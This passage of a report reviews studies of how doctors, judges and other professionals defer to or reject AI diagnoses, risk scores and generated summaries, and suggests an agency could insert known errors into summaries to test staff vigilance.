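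The doctors also worked under unusual conditions, since they couldn't examine anyone. Microsoft compared the system with individual doctors rather than teams of specialists. Nobody received treatment based on the doctors' or the system's answers, so the study can't show whether using the system would have made patients healthier.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested OpenAI's o1 model on cases that included past emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three moments between a patient's arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 55%. This makes it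 less likely that the models' advantage comes only from tidy, invented cases. But the model worked from notes that hospital staff had already written, so its success depended partly on their observations.

Both *Science* studies compare doctors with machines, but neither shows what doctors do when a machine's assessment differs from their own. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. That would test the system on real people, but it wouldn't measure deference, because the doctors would have no advice to follow or reject.

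### Outside medicine

The evidence about other professions is limited. In the British asylum pilots and the survey of American judges, people answered questions about their use of generated text, but nobody tested whether they would notice a mistake in it. The withdrawn court rulings show that serious mistakes can get past a judge's staff, but not how often this happens.

Experiments with other kinds of AI advice offer some indirect evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong about an easy case, an estimated 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed it. Professional training might offer some protection, although the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which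 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The effort of correcting a mistake may be especially important in offices. A lawyer who doubts a paragraph in a generated draft has to do the research that the draft was supposed to save her. A manager who doubts a summary of 200 job applications has to read them. In the medical experiments, everything the doctor needed was in a short case description, so checking took unusually little effort. These experiments may therefore understate how often busy professionals accept a mistake.

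Diagnosis experiments also don't test reliance on summaries. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with her own, but a recruiter who reads only a summary may have no opinion of the applicant to compare it with. The measures of adoption and resistance require an initial answer, so they can't detect the recruiter's reliance on the summary.

### Scores and text compared

Professionals defer to wrong advice from both kinds of tool. Radiologists followed many of the false suggestions attached to mammograms, and the doctors in Qazi's study did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. The sizes of these effects aren't comparable because the tasks, the errors and the participants' experience differed. In studies of both kinds of tool, doctors also rejected advice that would have improved their answers.

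Unlike a score, generated text can include reasons for its conclusion. A score of 5 gives a judge only a number, but a paragraph can point to a fact about the defendant that she overlooked, which helps her if the fact matters and misleads her if it doesn't. Prose might also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in experiments with written explanations generated from forecasts of a household's electricity use. But the "readers" were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so whether people would react the same way is unknown.

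Professionals also often choose when to consult a language model, whereas a court or agency usually supplies a score in every case. This choice may not protect their judgement, because people are most likely to ask for help when they are unsure, and unsure people are easier to persuade. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answers to the final question, and 84% switched to the assistant's answer. In the third, participants were very confident, and 42% switched. The two sets of questions differed in other ways, but within each experiment the less confident participants were easier to persuade.

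These experiments do not show what happens when professionals use generated text for years. Goh's trial, Chanda's trial and Qazi's first trial each lasted between 20 and 75 minutes. Studies of judges and caseworkers using risk scores have run much longer, and in several places the scores' influence faded as people returned to old habits. The influence of generated text could also fade if users catch enough mistakes to become wary. But text could prove harder to give up than scores, because officials who use scores still read the files, while those who rely on summaries would have to start reading them again.

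An agency could test whether its staff become better or worse at noticing errors by occasionally inserting a known error into a summary over several years. A safeguard would correct each error before anyone acted on the decision. The test would also give staff the feedback that Jones's participants needed before they stopped trusting a bad assistant.
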